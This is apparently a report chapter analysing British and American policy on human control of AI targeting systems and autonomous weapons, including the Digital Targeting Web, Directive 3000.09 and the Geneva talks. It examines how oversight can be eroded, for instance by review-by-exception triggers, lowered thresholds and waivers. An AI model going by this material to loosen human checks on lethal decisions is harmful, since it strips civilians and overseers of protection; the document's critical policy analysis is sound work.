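The ministry says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. Computer Weekly quotes it as requiring "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". POST describes British policy as "meaningful human control", which includes human responsibility and accountability, and says Britain does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human involvement.

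A flexible rule makes some sense, because an active protection system that has half a second to stop a grenade needs a different rule from a rocket aimed at a depot in a town. But the British phrase specifies no situation in which a person must approve a strike, and the American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is just as flexible. Drone Wars UK calls the British policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is harsh, but a battery commander could not tell from the British phrase whether he may leave his guns in automatic mode overnight.

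A less obvious weakness is that the rule applies to weapons, while Asgard is a network. In Estonia one program identified targets, another matched them with weapons, and drones were available to attack them. If officials assess each product separately, they might find that no single product identifies, selects and attacks targets, although the whole network does. POST describes the web as a decision-support system for human operators, which is accurate only while an operator still makes the decision.

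Asgard currently has a human in the loop, but the i Paper reported after the July 2025 briefing that the system could technically run without human oversight. Insiders did not rule out running it that way if ethical and legal considerations changed.

### Autonomous by default, human by exception

In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on planning slides that describe the Digital Targeting Web as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Under such a design, software automatically moves a target from one step to the next and calls a person only when a rule requires it.

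The slides are evidence of what some planners want, but they do not prove that ministers have agreed to it, that a firm has built it, or that the rules of engagement would permit it. The slogan also does not specify which step of the kill chain it applies to, which matters because forwarding radar data by default is very different from firing by default.

The ministry takes a milder position in *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, which it published for its suppliers. One of the book's guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". The ministry asks for "policy-as-code", meaning rules written into the software so that it applies them automatically, and for records that nobody can alter. It also wants the web to identify targets automatically and present them to users.

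Yet the same document requires humans to "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Presumably the AI is meant to augment and the humans to decide, but the sentence reverses these roles. This is probably a drafting slip, since the scenario beside it has people checking the AI's output against the rules of engagement. It is still awkward, because suppliers will design from the document. A firm that had seen both the book and the slides would need to ask whether a target with no warning attached should wait for a person or go straight to the guns.

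Another of the project's principles is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), which draws on interviews with British officials, officers and companies, criticises this principle. In a passage quoted by UK Defence Journal, it argues that safeguards are extra steps and cannot speed up targeting, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object.

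The comparison holds if the baseline is a chain with no checks, but today's chain has many slow ones. If software can look up in a second whether a building is protected, and an officer now spends ten minutes phoning round to find out, the army can keep the check and gain speed. Other checks need time, such as watching a farmhouse to see whether anyone lives there, and a planner who takes the principle literally has a reason to leave them out.

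Supporters of automation also point to the number of targets. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 a day, or 125 an hour. If each takes five minutes to review, the work requires 11 reviewers on duty at a time, or 33 across three shifts, which a large headquarters could probably find. If all 3,000 arrived during a six-hour attack, 42 reviewers would be needed at once. Reviewing by exception is therefore easier to justify during sudden surges than as routine practice.

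### Carns and the way out of the loop

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times reported that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) relays the report, including one official's remark that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

The remark apparently came from Al Carns, then the armed forces minister. According to a summary of the interview by Vesti.ru, a Russian state outlet, he said people should take part in choosing targets, but that it must always be possible to take them out of the loop. He expected this only in exceptional circumstances.

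Except in exceptional circumstances, therefore, a person chooses under Carns's rule, while software proceeds under the slides' rule. A brigade following Carns's rule would need someone to order the change to automatic fire, and an inspector could ask who gave the order and why. Under the slides' rule, automatic operation needs no order, so the brigade would have to justify bringing a person in.

His argument about adversaries supports less than it seems to. Britain has the same duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution even if its enemy disregards the law. A faster enemy might leave less time to carry them out, but that argument applies to particular weapons and situations, as does the argument for automatic defence against rockets.

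Carns was talking only about having the ability to take people out of the loop in an emergency, but even that requires an army to build and test a mode that works without them beforehand. Patriot had such a mode for years. Official guidance was to leave it off, but crews turned it on when Scuds began to arrive.

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has shifted his view in the same direction. In 2014 he chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from fighters. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, he told the Guardian that he now thinks AI can apply a moral framework designed by people, with a human on the loop.

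Omand wants only to put the military's existing ethics into a form that a machine can use. Some of it would be easy to write down, such as a list of buildings to avoid. The military value of destroying one howitzer would be harder to specify, because a commander would have to keep updating it during the battle.

It is uncertain how much of this is government policy now. Britain has since changed its prime minister and defence secretary, as Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports. By November Louise Sandher-Jones was armed forces minister, according to London Business News' *Intelligence budgets, tax bills and Ukraine aid*.

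### One howitzer, by exception

Suppose the brigade at the river crossing uses a targeting web that works by exception at every step, including firing. After a drone finds the enemy howitzer, the software identifies it, chooses a battery and sends the order to fire, unless one of its rules, called triggers, brings in a person.

British forces already have documents from which to draw such rules. Tollast and colleagues describe a Targeting and Effects Directive, which defines the permitted targets and who may take which decisions. Besides the rules of engagement, there is guidance on civilian casualties, and lists name the places that forces may not strike or may strike only under restrictions. A plausible set of triggers might look like this:

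| What brings a person in | Who would probably set it |
|---|---|
| The object is not in an approved class of target | Ministers and senior commanders, in the directive |
| A protected building is within 300 metres | A higher headquarters, with ministers deciding on the most sensitive sites |
| The software expects civilian deaths above a set limit | Ministers and senior commanders |
| Recognition confidence is below 95 per cent, or only one sensor has seen the gun | The brigade commander |
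| The sighting is more than five minutes old, or the map record more than six months old | The brigade commander, advised by intelligence staff |
| Friendly troops are inside the shell's danger area | The brigade commander |

A howitzer alone in a field, seen by a drone and a radar two minutes ago, triggers none of these rules, so the guns fire without anyone having looked at it. The howitzer beside the farmhouse triggers the second rule if the farmhouse is on the protected list, and an officer then receives the drone video and a question.

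The most important setting is what the guns do if the officer doesn't answer in time. It determines whether he must approve every strike or decides only on the most difficult targets. The phrase "by exception" could mean either.

The triggers can also miss the mistakes that matter most. If the software labels a plywood decoy as a howitzer with 98 per cent confidence, the label passes the confidence test. At Minab the database listed the school as a military building, so a rule about protected buildings would not have flagged it. The rule about old map records might have stopped the strike, because it doesn't depend on the label being right.

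Let *f* be the share of wrong targets that the triggers flag, and *c* the share of flagged errors that the reviewer then catches. Then:

errors that get through = wrong targets × (1 − *f* × *c*)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong. If hurried reviewers look at every target and catch 70 per cent of the errors, 6 get through. By exception, the reviewers see far fewer targets and can spend longer on each, so perhaps they catch 90 per cent of the errors that reach them:

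| Share of wrong targets the triggers flag | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.9 |
| 75% | 6.5 |
| 50% | 11 |

The brigade makes fewer mistakes with very good triggers than when tired people check everything, but nearly twice as many with mediocre ones. The reviewers may never find out, because they don't see the targets that the triggers fail to flag. Flagging more targets also produces more false alarms, which leave reviewers less time to check each target carefully.

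Commanders will be tempted to adjust the settings. One reviewer who spends five minutes on each target can handle 12 an hour. If the 300-metre rule holds 30 targets an hour for review, the quickest way to clear the queue is to cut the distance to 100 metres. Officers in Gaza reportedly did something similar by lowering Lavender's threshold on days when they were short of targets.

Whoever controls the settings therefore has much of the control over the strikes. Tollast and colleagues expect that in a big war, mid-level or even junior commanders will have to authorise most strikes, and that ministers will bear the political consequences of actions they did not control. They advise ministers to delegate more, "or at least be more precise in the parameters they set out for targeting". Policy-as-code would enforce such parameters, provided a captain could not change a limit set by a minister.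 The brigade could let the captain widen a safety distance without approval but require a superior's approval to narrow it. The unalterable record that the ministry wants would show who changed which settings.

### What the web needs, and the proposed guardrails

RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, by Noah Sylvia, published on 3 November 2026, finds that the project has strong foundations but gaps in its implementation. Sylvia argues that success depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus. He recommends that the web's leaders have enough authority to align budgets across the services, and that the ministry publish its technical standards so that firms can build compatible parts. He also makes recommendations on digital skills shortages, unclear funding and exercises at realistic scale.

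These are mostly conditions for the web to work at all. None of the eight key recommendations settles who approves a strike, though two would help. Published standards could let outsiders see which data each trigger relies on, and the army could use large exercises to measure how many wrong targets the triggers miss. Sylvia also wants approval methods that let engineers improve the software in small, secure steps. This suits most of the web, but every update to the recognition software could change which targets set off a trigger, so the army would need to measure the missed targets again.

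Reviewers who see only the hard cases need more training than those who see every case, because they get little practice on easy ones. A shortage of money may limit that training. The National Audit Office's *£298bn defence plan lays foundations for SDR delivery, but cost pressures remain* reports that the ministry's investment plan, published on 30 June 2026, was still £1.2 billion short over four years. The ministry had saved money partly by reducing the forces' proposed spending on readiness, including training.

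*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing, openness about how the forces use AI, and British efforts to shape international governance. It also raises concerns about dependence on American technology and reports fears in Westminster of a "kill switch". Asgard's use of Anduril's software in Estonia is an example of this dependence. If an ally or supplier cut off the software, a brigade that had kept only enough staff to handle exceptions could not go back to checking targets by hand.

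In August 2026 Britain also gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, whose battlefield data it can use to train military AI. Cole and Wilkinson think the data offer crucial insights into modern war. The data could well improve recognition of Russian howitzers, but the army would still have to test the trained models where it expects to fight, because a model trained on summer fields in Ukraine may do worse in a snowy Estonian forest.

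A mandatory test of the howitzer design could include decoys, farm machinery and an occupied house missing from the map. The army would count how many of these the system sent to the guns as targets without a person seeing them, and ministers would set the highest acceptable number before the test began. The ministry could publish the results and a list of the steps that software may complete without a person, but keep the safety distances secret, because an enemy who knew them could park his guns just inside them to slow every attack.

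## American rules on autonomous weapons and targeting

The United States has specified in more detail than Britain which weapons need extra approval before the military develops or fields them. Its main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive covers only weapons. The joint targeting doctrine, which the military revised in April 2026, covers earlier steps such as nominating and ranking targets.

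### How the directive sorts weapons

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon's category depends on who selects its targets:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
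- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop, and autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. The last pairing is inexact, because the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. A weapon with a human on the loop can therefore need the same approval as one that no operator can stop.

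A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find and identify possible targets, choose when to fire and steer the weapon in, as long as an operator selects the target. Ukrainian drones that hold a target the pilot has picked would be semi-autonomous, while drones that search an area for a class of target would be autonomous.

The 2023 edition of the directive was the first to define "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, but not a model of tank. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the term had caused considerable confusion, and he considers the definition the most significant clarification in the new text.

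The 2023 reissue also dropped a sentence about drones. In 2012 the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not attack targets that no authorised person had selected. Much of the rule still follows from the definitions, since a drone intended to pick its own target after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, but designers must now infer this themselves.

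### No rule that a person must be in the loop

The directive's central standard is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgement may concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander can exercise that judgement before the weapon has detected anything. Anticipatory control, in Baum and Laux's terms, could therefore be enough to meet the standard.

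Many people believe the directive requires more than this, including some who ought to know it well. Gregory Allen's article for the think tank CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, gives two examples from 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for counter-drone weapons, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". General Mike Murray, who was then promoting the Army's 20-second targeting chain, thought current policy supported his view that a person must take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human. Allen replies that no Pentagon policy contained such a requirement or ever used the phrase "human in the loop".

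The mistake might have led Pelini's office to rule out automatic defences that the directive expressly permits, and it might lead legislators to see no need for a safeguard they think already exists. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong about the text, which provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input, though the official may have been describing what they believe happens in practice.

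### Three land weapons in the flowchart

Autonomous weapons need approval from a panel of senior officials unless they fall under an exemption. The 2023 edition includes a flowchart with four questions, and a "yes" to any of them means that the weapon can skip this senior review. Here is how three land weapons fare:

| Question | Guided shell | Base-defence gun | Tank-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|---|
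| Has an earlier review covered it, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | Yes | No | No |
| Is it a supervised defence of a crewed base or vehicle against objects, in a time-critical or saturation attack? | – | Yes | No |
| Is it a supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles against objects? | – | – | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects? | – | – | No |
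| Is a senior review required? | No | No | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

The shell in the table flies to coordinates that an officer has chosen. A shell that follows an operator's laser spot falls outside the directive because the operator guides it by hand. A shell with a seeker that searches for a vehicle as it comes down is harder to classify. It counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only the target they selected.

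The chance that a seeker finds vehicles other than its target depends on the area it searches. A circle with a radius of 100 metres covers about 0.03 square kilometres. If there are two other vehicles per square kilometre, the seeker will find an average of 0.06 of them, and the crew can wait for a clear moment. A drone that searches a box five kilometres by two would find an average of 20. Tactics can't reliably keep that many vehicles out of its way, so the drone's software has to select the target.

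The base-defence gun shoots down rockets and drones, and an operator can stop it. According to Scharre, the 2012 edition required such a weapon to be in the same place as the people it defended, so that someone could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, the weapon may be located elsewhere and defend the base over a network. The exemption covers only "materiel", meaning equipment, so it would no longer apply if the operators set the gun to fire automatically at people approaching the fence.

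However, equipment can have people inside it. Scharre lists aircraft and vehicles among the objects that the exempted weapons may target. On that reading, a supervised air defence system could be exempt from senior review even though it might fire at a crewed aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003. The directive doesn't define "time-critical" either. An operator with 40 seconds to deal with a single drone might have time to decide, but officials could still classify the attack as time-critical.

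The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader still. Scharre points out that it does not require the attack to be time-critical or the defence to be local. Suppose one of the brigade's robots carries a gun that automatically fires at enemy vehicles threatening the other robots, while an operator watches. The weapon could arguably be exempt from the review even if the robots are advancing into enemy territory and the "defence" is part of an attack.

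The tank-hunting drone fails all four questions because a class of tank is not a specific target group. A commander might try to avoid the review by selecting one formation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. At 20 km/h, each tank could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 140 square kilometres. If other enemy tanks are nearby, the swarm may be unable to distinguish the ones the commander approved. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may keep searching.

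### What the reviewers check, and how a weapon can avoid them

Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator. By the fielding stage, the weapon must have undergone realistic tests and a legal review, and there must be evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways.

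These criteria cover several problems from earlier cases but contain no numbers. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to zero. Scharre also notes that testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, whereas the old text required testing to "ensure" this. The change is realistic, since no test can prove that a weapon will never fail, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

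An approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings take it substantially outside what the reviewers approved. A tank-hunting drone approved for use in an empty desert would probably need one if it moved to roads full of civilian traffic. A defensive gun that was exempt from senior review would not need one if it moved from an outpost to a busy airfield, but it would still have to go through the ordinary testing that the directive requires of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

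The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Scharre calls this an escape clause, and the 2023 edition of the directive made it easier to use by letting any one of the reviewing officials request a waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of every waiver and to report each year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

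It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. CSIS reported in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had tried to get a weapon approved through it, which Allen took as evidence of how demanding it was. Another possible explanation is that the exemptions covered everything the services wanted to field. Laboratory work and early experiments don't count either way, because the directive does not cover the science and technology phase. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 reissue and co-wrote the aircraft-identification studies, confirmed this to reporters, according to Breaking Defense, and said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

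A weapon can also avoid the review because of how its makers and users intend to operate it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. If the Pentagon intends to use such a drone only with an operator making that decision, the drone is semi-autonomous. Commanders need approval to switch to autonomous use unless an exemption applies, but in war the switch might technically require only a new setting.

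### Targeting software falls outside the directive

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so Maven, a decision-support system, would seem to fall outside it even if its output leads to a thousand strikes. The distinction is reasonable when a person examines each target nomination, but if people approve nominations with little checking, software can have more influence over who dies than some weapons that go to senior review.

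The boundary will become harder to apply as software takes on more of the chain. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, announced plans for a network of AI agents to support commanders, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. AI agents are programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. Just Security says it is unclear where they would fit in the directive's categories, and suggests that autonomy may eventually lie more in the network linking the weapons than in any single weapon. Britain's rule has the same weakness when officials apply it to Asgard's separate parts.

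### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The rules for the earlier steps are in the joint targeting doctrine. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change, and the only public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition and described it in June.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which "a human initiates actions". It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

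It matters which actions the AI initiates. If it sends a drone to look at a wood while an officer watches, the officer can easily correct a mistake. If it orders guns to fire unless the officer objects, he is on the loop rather than in it for the most serious decision in the chain. The published quotations don't distinguish between these cases. They also define the loop by who starts an action, whereas the usual test is whether a strike can happen without a person's approval. By that test, the AI could initiate a target nomination and a person would still be in the loop for the strike.

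The doctrine warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" that require clear ethical guidelines. Bloomberg reports that it does not supply those guidelines. An appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use.

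The doctrine also supports using AI as a safeguard, because software may quickly compare data from several platforms to verify information. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check might have flagged the school at Minab, unless the public sources had copied the same old record.

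Asked about the new text, the Pentagon said it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This statement about the present doesn't contradict the doctrine chapter, which describes a possible future. But "critical operational decisions" could mean only the decision to switch on an automatic gun, which might then fire at a hundred drones without anyone approving the individual shots.

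### The overdue update

In early June 2026, President Trump issued a national security memorandum on AI. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, described it as an order to the military and national security agencies to adopt the technology faster. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, so the new version was due in early September.

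The deadline passed without a public version. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report, says officials were still revising the text and had not published it by the end of September. There seems to have been no announcement since. The 2023 edition is therefore the latest known version, and nobody outside the government can say what the update changes. The Pentagon might have issued the update quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine, although the law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

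Talks at the United Nations in early September hint at where American policy may be heading. Adevărul reports that on the last day in Geneva, the United States and Russia pressed for about 15 hours to weaken a draft agreement on autonomous weapons. The final text no longer requires a person to verify targets identified by AI before an attack. Opposing that clause is consistent with the existing 2023 directive, which has no such requirement. The text also no longer requires the weapons to function predictably and safely. The directive demands something close to this, so if Washington takes the same position at home, the new directive would be weaker than the current one.

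Outsiders disagree about how much the update matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, fears that the Pentagon will move too fast, and told NOTUS that removing people from the kill chain would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expects any policy to be outdated within six months and wants it to account for what adversaries are doing. Horowitz worries less about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His argument is fair for weapons that miss or break down, since soldiers quickly notice those faults, but civilians may be harmed by weapons that reliably hit the wrong target.

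### Limits proposed by the Senate, and the Anthropic dispute

Horowitz wants Congress to write the central role of human judgement into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill would do some of this. It would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress.

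Like the directive, the bill does not define the judgement it requires. But its clause on planning attacks would apply the standard to software such as Maven, which the directive does not cover. An administration could not remove the requirement by revising its own policy. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and it is unclear whether the limits have survived. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber wants.

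The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude model, was over limits set by a supplier. According to NDTV, the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon said in June that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Both sides said that people should make the important decisions, but Anthropic's position would rule out a weapon that selects its own targets until the technology improves, while the directive would let officials approve one.

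### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the update was overdue, the Pentagon began building an organisation to supply many more autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A four-star officer will lead the command, which would join 11 existing combatant commands, the newest of which is Space Command, dating from 2019.

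Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

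The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used to destroy them. The mission does not change who may approve a strike. The command's influence will come from what it buys and how fast, much like that of the Army's October order to field autonomous fires and combat vehicles by the end of fiscal 2028.

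The Autonomous Warfare Command could also expose a gap in Directive 3000.09. Combatant commands mainly use weapons that the services develop, and the directive gives the services most of the duties to test weapons and submit them for review. It gives the same duties to Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to have similar "service-like authorities", but the 2023 text does not name it. The updated directive should name it. Otherwise, the buyer with the strongest interest in autonomous weapons might have less clearly defined duties than the Army.

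### A survey of ten AI projects

Rules also need people to apply them. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools for identifying targets automatically and for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* summarises the answers, which concern six tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo, not the directive.

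Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Six had identified risks in operating their systems, which may be a good sign, since a team that finds none may not have looked hard enough.

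Ten projects are too few to show how common the problems are. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, three out of ten would fit a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Some projects were also at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have settled its monitoring plans. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets came in a memo and did not have the force of a department instruction.

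The office that helps to teach project teams about the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. Three people dividing 300 projects equally could spend a little over two working days a year on each, while ten could spend about a week and a half. Officials on the surveyed projects said more access to such expertise would help them.

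The auditors recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and clarify the duties of the office that oversees this work. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. In January, Hegseth had argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Leaving the posts empty makes little sense even on that view, because a project team that can get quick advice on testing and monitoring is less likely to lose months correcting a mistake.

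## The questions an army must settle before it sets a level

American, British and Australian policy all leave a brigade commander to work out what "appropriate" human involvement means for his guns. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, gives a fictional example of the result. An ally's AI model recommends a strike with 94 per cent confidence, and an Australian officer has ninety seconds to authorise it. He has no procedure for this and does not know whether his own country's standard or the ally's applies, so he invents a procedure on the spot. Although the strike goes well, he thinks about it for the next six months.

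### Which decisions a person must make

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, wants a person to make every decision to kill in close ground combat. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the Khowst mountains in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were hurt, and one nearly lost his sight.

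The firefight is odd evidence for human judgement, because Ramos, a trained officer with several agreeing sources, still got it wrong. He accepts that software might have helped by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions, and objects only to letting it make the decision. Software matches pixels to patterns it has learned, whereas a soldier who sees a child crouching by a road has to work out whether the child is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks more data will not enable software to make that judgement. The firefight can't test his claim, since there was no machine to compare him with, but it is a good example of responsibility, because he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his.

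Hepworth and colleagues propose that people make fewer decisions and make them earlier. Under "meaningful human command", as they call it, a commander sets the mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine chooses how to carry it out. They argue that "meaningful human control" requires a supervisor who can step in, which gives the enemy a radio link to jam and loses much of the machine's speed. An army can choose between these positions only within the law, and states disagree about what the law requires.

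### The dispute over "plan or decide upon"

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets and limit harm to civilians. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

These duties fall on people, not machines. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists this among the points that government experts in Geneva considered a possible basis for consensus. The harder issue is what counts as one attack. A commander might launch ten drones to search a valley for howitzers for an hour. If the whole hour is one attack, he can do his duty before launch by studying the valley and limiting the drones' targets, area and time. If each dive on a howitzer is a separate attack, someone has to verify that howitzer and weigh the harm around it, but nobody knows at launch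 where it will be.

The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits either reading. The case for involving a person in each strike is that proportionality depends on who is near the target at that moment. The International Committee of the Red Cross points out in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when or where. Article 57 also requires forces to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which is hard to do if nobody is watching.

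However, armies have long fired at places without seeing everyone there, as when a gunner shells a wood full of enemy troops, and the duty to verify extends only to what is feasible. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says the chair of the Geneva talks asked states whether people can exercise judgement and control "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". The points listed by Digital Watch suggest that they can, since they call for a commander or operator to judge "the operational context", partly by setting constraints on the weapon.

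Deciding at launch is easiest to defend if the facts the commander relied on will still hold at the last strike. They may hold for a weapon that spends an hour over an empty valley, but almost certainly won't for one that spends a day over a road that farmers use.

### The Geneva outcome

States have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement, but did not settle whether the agreement would be binding. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Delegates also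 argued over word order. In another United Nations transcript, Greece says it preferred the original wording on human judgement and control but can accept "control and human judgment".

The treaty's review conference met in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Beforehand, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, formally proposed negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

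On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. It did not commit to making the accord binding. Any one party could have blocked a stronger result. An army that fields autonomous weapons before 2028 will therefore probably have no dedicated treaty to follow and will have to decide for itself whether a person must be present at each strike.

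### Whether a final approval is enough

An army that has a person approve each strike may still keep very little human judgement. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that AI agents built on large language models can leave that person with almost nothing to decide. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a commander who tells the software in plain language that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks. The agent checks the available sensors, finds that three cameras recorded some blue matching the hostage's clothes, and works out which truck is most likely to be carrying the hostage. Older software would have needed someone to program the goal of finding the hostage in advance.

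An agent like this decides what to look for next and when to ask a person. It also interprets orders and conflicting reports, breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals, and remembers earlier events. Two scenes that look the same to an officer may therefore lead it to different conclusions. Davidovic thinks human judgement counts only if it helps to explain why the force struck this target rather than another. She compares the approving officer to a prosecutor who charges a suspect after the police report that he owned the right kind of gun but leave out that he has an alibi on video. The police's choice of evidence explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the charge.

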